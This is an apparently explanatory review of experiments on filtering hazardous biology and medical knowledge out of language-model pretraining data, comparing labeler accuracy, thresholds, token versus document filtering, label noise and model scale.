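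Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ from the artificial ones in the test. Harm may also be too nuanced to define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

The test also favoured Sonnet, because Sonnet had written the harmless documents and a version of it trained to be helpful without refusing had written the harmful ones. All the documents were answers to exam questions, so the test had few of the borderline cases that are common in a real corpus.

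Sonnet also never filtered the corpus alone. If it reviewed only what the small model had flagged, as the name "two-step" suggests, its mistakes on harmful documents could only add misses. That explains why a filter would be weaker at the same threshold, but not why it would do worse than no filter. The slight rise may be chance. The team gives an error of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy for its main result, and an error of that size moves the relative score by about 0.05.

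The experiment is some evidence that a 0.02 lead in F1 on artificial documents does little to predict which filter will work, but it is poor evidence that large labelers make bad filters.

### What the 33% reduction means

The team chose the small model alone and reported that filtering with it reduced harmful capability by 33%. At their threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. The 33% is the reduction in the model's margin above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

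Each accuracy has an error of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction could easily be from 28% to 39%. The unfiltered model was also medium-sized and knew little about the subject, so the filter had little knowledge to remove.

Some of those 8.7 points may come from tricks, such as picking the longest answer, rather than from knowledge. A model that has partly learned such tricks can beat 25%, and removing documents about weapons would not remove the tricks.

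At this threshold, the false flags caused no significant drop in scores on prose, code, general knowledge and natural science. Mathematics scores were noisier, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. When the team made the filter too aggressive, the model mainly got worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what it wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision but not how many documents it missed.

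The model trained on the filtered data still showed two-thirds of the measured ability. The filter may have missed documents that teach this ability, the model may have learned the answers from legitimate science, or part of the score may come from test-taking tricks. Researchers can't separate these causes by testing a single filter, but they can learn more by deliberately adding errors to the labels.

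### Adding random errors to a good labeler

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They took the labels from their best token labeler, the pair of models with 224 million parameters, and flipped each label with probability r. They then trained a series of language models, with up to 521 million parameters, on data filtered with each noisy set of labels.

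A label is right after this step if the labeler was right and the label stayed, or if the labeler was wrong and the flip corrected it. If the labeler is right with probability a, the error rate is therefore

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The labeler's accuracy was a = 0.89, so its error rate was 11% before any flipping. Flipping 10% of the labels raises this to 18.8%. The increase is less than 10 points because some flips correct labels that were wrong. The 11% is the rate of disagreement with labels that are themselves imperfect, so the labeler's true error rate could be higher or lower.

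To measure the effect, they asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

Loss here measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A slowdown of 100 means the filtered model learned as much medicine as an unfiltered model would with a hundredth of the compute. A better filter produces a larger slowdown.

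Small increases in the labelling error rate greatly reduced the slowdown when the rate was low, making the filter much less effective, but had little effect once many labels were already wrong.

Rathi and Radford describe the curve as a power law without explaining it, but arithmetic gives a likely reason. If the labeler misses medical tokens at the same rate as it makes errors overall, the last column shows how much more medical text reaches the model in each row than in the row above.

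| Labels flipped | Error rate | Increase in missed medical text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 11.0% | – |
| 10% | 18.8% | 71% |
| 20% | 26.6% | 41% |
| 30% | 34.4% | 29% |
| 40% | 42.2% | 23% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 18% |

Language models usually improve by similar amounts each time their relevant training data doubles, so the proportional increase matters more than the number of extra tokens. A given number of extra labelling errors therefore does more harm when the labeler is more accurate. If a labeler is wrong 1% of the time, flipping 1% of its labels nearly doubles the amount of text it misses.

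*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in a very different test. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the ability to remove. They made the Spanish stories by machine translation, so they knew every correct label and could leave a chosen share of the Spanish in the data. With ordinary filtering, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through.

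The two tests simulate different kinds of labelling error. Flipping token labels at random lets through isolated words from every part of medicine. The Spanish test lets through whole stories, from which a model can learn grammar as well as vocabulary. Real labelers make patterned errors, such as missing one format or one specialist topic, so the text they miss is probably more like the stories. If a labeler misses 5% of harmful text because it misses one topic completely, the model could learn that topic well but none of the others. The average loss over the whole subject would barely reflect this.

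Unfiltered data early in training also does lasting harm. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective than one used throughout. A developer who discovers a faulty labeler partway through a run can therefore recover only part of the benefit of filtering by replacing it.

Shilov and colleagues propose a training method that depends less on perfect labels. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, which in this test was Spanish. The reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Text labelled as Spanish can change only this part, which the team deletes after training. Spanish stories that the labeller missed can change any part of the network, but in practice they mostly change the reserved part, where the relevant knowledge already is.

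At every miss rate above zero, the method removed more Spanish than filtering did, but it left the model somewhat worse at English. In a larger test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of other subjects by about 6%.

### When test scores do predict the result

Rathi and Radford also trained models on data filtered by each of the labelers in their size and design comparison, from ModernBERT-large to their best model. They set each labeler's threshold so that it flagged exactly 20% of tokens, which kept a labeler from looking better just because it removed more text.

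When labelers had better test scores, the models trained on the data they filtered generally came closer to the goal of knowing little about medicine while keeping their other abilities.

This seems to conflict with the Anthropic result from Chen and colleagues, but the two experiments tested their labelers on different kinds of text. Rathi and Radford's labelled examples included pages from the web collection they used for pretraining, while Chen and colleagues used only generated answers. Chen and colleagues also compared a single labeler with a two-step filter, so both the labeler and the arrangement differed. Test scores are probably a useful guide when the test text comes from the pretraining corpus and the filters remove the same amount.

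Even then, a labeler's score can mislead if it is measured on the wrong units, such as documents instead of tokens. Rathi and Radford's document labeler had an F1 of 0.941 on web pages, compared with 0.894 for the token labeler. But for their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for filtering whole documents.

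The document labels were accurate for whole documents, but medical text appeared in many more documents than they flagged. The document labeler flagged 18% of documents, while by the token labels, 37% were more than 10% medical and only about 23% contained no medical tokens. A document filter that agreed perfectly with its labels would therefore still pass many short medical passages, and its F1 would not count them as misses.

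### Lowering the threshold to make up for a poor labeler

A developer who can't get a better labeler can lower the threshold of a poor one. Rathi and Radford argue that this can make even a poor labeler a good filter if the trained model is large enough.

Suppose 20% of a corpus is medical, and a poor labeler set to a very low threshold removes 99% of the medical text and half of everything else. Medical text then makes up only about 0.5% of what is left. A large model may learn other subjects well enough from the remaining half, but it will have little medical text to learn from.

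To test this, they trained models of up to 521 million parameters while masking increasing shares of the tokens. A model can read a masked token but does not learn to predict it. As the models grew, stricter filtering brought them closer to the best combination of high medical loss and low loss on other subjects. It also made them worse at everything, including subjects unrelated to medicine.

The experiment doesn't fully support the claim about bad labelers, because it tested different thresholds on only one labeler, which was a good one. A bad labeler may give some harmful text very low scores because it fails to recognise the subject, as small guard models do with specialist terms. To catch that text, a developer would have to lower the threshold until the filter removed almost everything. The argument also assumes nearly unlimited compute, and a developer with limited data can't easily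 replace the half of the corpus that a strict filter removes.

False flags mainly harm the model's performance on subjects close to the filtered one. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same medical stand-in and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. One filter removed the documents that were most medical, up to 20% of all tokens, and another removed medical tokens at the same 20% rate. The table shows how much each filter raised the largest model's loss on correct answers to test questions. A higher number means the model gave the correct answers a lower probability.

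| Filter | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

Both filters raised the loss on biology about a third as much as they raised the loss on medicine, and they hardly affected general knowledge. A developer who looked only at a broad average would miss most of the increase in loss. Chen and colleagues' aggressive filters had the same effect on chemistry and biology.

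Token filtering more than doubled the damage to biology here, as well as the damage to medicine. Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter over many thresholds and found that token filtering could reach the same medical loss with less damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi used only one setting for each filter at this size, so we can't tell from their figures which filter offers the better trade-off.

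### A keyword list and a classifier at 6.9 billion parameters

*Deep Ignorance* tests biology filters on much larger models, with text closer to real hazards. O'Brien and colleagues trained three main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. They left the first model's data unfiltered. For the second, they filtered with the keyword list alone in both pretraining and annealing, the shorter final phase. For the third, they used the list alone in pretraining, but in annealing they used the ModernBERT classifier to recheck the documents the list flagged.

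The two filtered models were trained on data from the same filter for the first 500 billion tokens and from different filters only for the last 50 billion. The scores are for WMDP's biology questions, and a lower score means the model has less of the unwanted knowledge.

| Filter | All 1,273 questions | 405 with shortcuts | 868 without shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
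| Keyword list alone | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Keyword list, with classifier in annealing | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

On the full set, the list alone looks better by 1.25 points. That lead comes entirely from questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. On the rest, the model whose data the classifier had rechecked scores 0.81 points lower, a difference of seven questions out of 868 and well within chance. (The two subsets imply 39.28% for the list-only model on all questions, so one of its published figures is slightly wrong.)

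Each filter cut the unfiltered model's margin over guessing by about half on the questions without shortcuts. This is more than the 33% cut in Anthropic's experiment, but the two experiments used different models, subjects and questions.

The classifier kept millions of documents that the list would have removed from the annealing data. If many of them had helped the third model learn the unwanted biology, the model should have scored higher on questions about that biology. It didn't, at least on the questions without shortcuts. The classifier's decisions to keep these documents therefore seem mostly right, or at least mostly harmless.

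O'Brien and colleagues also tried the other combinations. In the cloze version of the test, the model rates how likely each answer is without being shown the other options, which makes it harder to find the right answer by elimination.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP without shortcuts | WMDP cloze | Four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
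| List | List | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| List | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

All four filters have similar effects on the unwanted knowledge, and their ranking differs between the two WMDP columns. The list-only model scores 0.69 points higher here than in the previous table, although it is the same kind of model answering the same questions. Differences of a point or two between filters therefore mean little.

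Adding the classifier in annealing raised the general average by one to two points. Most of the gain is on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where models with a list-only pretraining filter improved from 47.29% to 54.05%. Fewer false flags may explain only part of the gain. The team replaced the removed documents with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so the classifier also changed the data mixture.

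The filtered models' cloze scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the models learned little from the data the filters missed, as far as the test can detect, and that much of their remaining multiple-choice score comes from comparing the answer options.

Fine-tuning results support this reading, since a little further training might bring out any hidden knowledge that missed documents had left in a model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the biology scores of models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training, but it did not raise the scores of the filtered models. Training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so the filtered model's low score was not due to unfamiliarity with the format.

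The test favoured the filter in one respect, because the team took its keywords from the same collection of papers that were used to write the WMDP questions. A developer whose keyword list leaves out a dangerous topic would not see the gap in a score like this one.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data from a more permissive filter, which could show how additional misses affect the trained model. They raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, so the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the list alone. They released the model but left it out of their comparison of filters, so their results lack the most direct evidence on the threshold's effect.

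### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

Even with perfect labels, a filter might not remove exactly the text that gives a model the ability a developer wants to prevent. Rathi and Radford train their labelers to find text that contains medical knowledge, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. The two overlap heavily, as the success of their filters shows, but a document can mention a disease without teaching anything useful about it, and text that doesn't look medical can still improve a model's medical ability.

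GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from short passages in a few of its English training documents. A labeler asked for each document's main language would have correctly labeled those documents English, so a filter that used these labels to remove French documents would have kept them.

The way a classifier learns makes the gap wider. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that select *good* text, by training a classifier to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier of this kind, trained on equal numbers of both, gives a document x the score

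s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in each collection. The score is high for a document that is much more typical of the good collection than of the web. It doesn't measure how much a model would learn from the document.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that training models on only the highest-scoring web pages usually improved their answers to test questions. But for several of the good collections, strict selection made the models worse at predicting text from that collection, sometimes worse than models trained on the unfiltered web. The classifier gave high scores to pages that looked unlike ordinary web text, and these pages suited the tests better than the collection as a whole did.

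A harm classifier has the same form, with harmful and harmless examples in place of the two collections. It gives high scores to text typical of the harmful examples and rare among the harmless ones. A passage that teaches an important step in ordinary textbook language will score low, because many of the harmless examples read the same way. This follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have measured how often it happens with weapons-related text.

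Research on image generators offers a loose comparison. In tests described in *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers varied the share of unsafe images in a generator's training data. This strongly affected how much nudity and sexual content the model produced, but hardly affected hate and self-harm content, which depend more on context. Even with no unsafe training images, about 16% of outputs were unsafe. The paper therefore recommends strict filtering only for the categories where training examples strongly affect outputs, and other measures for the rest.

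One alternative is to estimate a text's effect on the model directly. Influence functions estimate how a model's performance on a chosen test would change if a given training example had more or less weight. Chen and colleagues suggest using them to choose what to remove, as do Rathi and Radford. Glarou and Jaggi are more doubtful, arguing that any rule for selecting data only predicts what a model will learn from the remaining data, so unwanted learning can persist even when the selection is sophisticated.

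### Whether larger models learn from the items a filter misses

So far, filtering has worked better on larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters, for both document and token filters. The larger models also trained on more text, and therefore on more medical passages that the filters had missed, but they still fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

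Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of a "U-shaped" curve, in which filtering gets more effective as models grow and then less effective, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn a fact, so a sufficiently capable one might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of missed documents. Shilov and colleagues cite the same risk as a reason to look for methods that tolerate bad labels.

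A low miss rate can still leave many harmful documents in a large corpus. At the middle threshold of the invented corpus, the filter missed 50 harmful documents per million. At that rate, about 20,000 harmful documents would remain in a corpus the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*. If the number of missed documents matters more than their share of the data, a developer who scales up the data needs a better labeler to keep that number from rising.

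Glarou and Jaggi's results contain a hint of this. They fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With document filtering, a model with 113 million parameters needed 130,000 tokens, while one with 1.03 billion needed 100,000, or about twenty papers of 5,000 tokens each. The larger model had trained on about nine times as much text, so the amount it needed fell even more as a share of its training text.

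This doesn't prove that twenty missed papers would undo a filter. The researchers gave the model its medical papers all at once at the end of training, while missed documents are scattered through a huge corpus. A model can also get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, and their filtered models still resisted learning the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the sensitive papers. With token filtering, Glarou and Jaggi's number rose with model size, from 160,000 to 230,000, though they also removed more tokens from the largest model's data.

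The image tests in *No Safe Dose* show no effect of model size. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, about 20% of the outputs were unsafe, and tripling the model's size to 3.6 billion parameters changed this by less than one percentage point. However, the tests compare only two sizes, and the result may not extend to laboratory procedures, which require much more precise knowledge than producing an unsafe picture.

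A model can also get the knowledge from sources other than the training documents a filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Rathi and Radford still expect filtering to be useful, because a model that lacks the background would have to reason in writing at length about the subject before answering, giving a monitor much more text in which to notice what the user wants.
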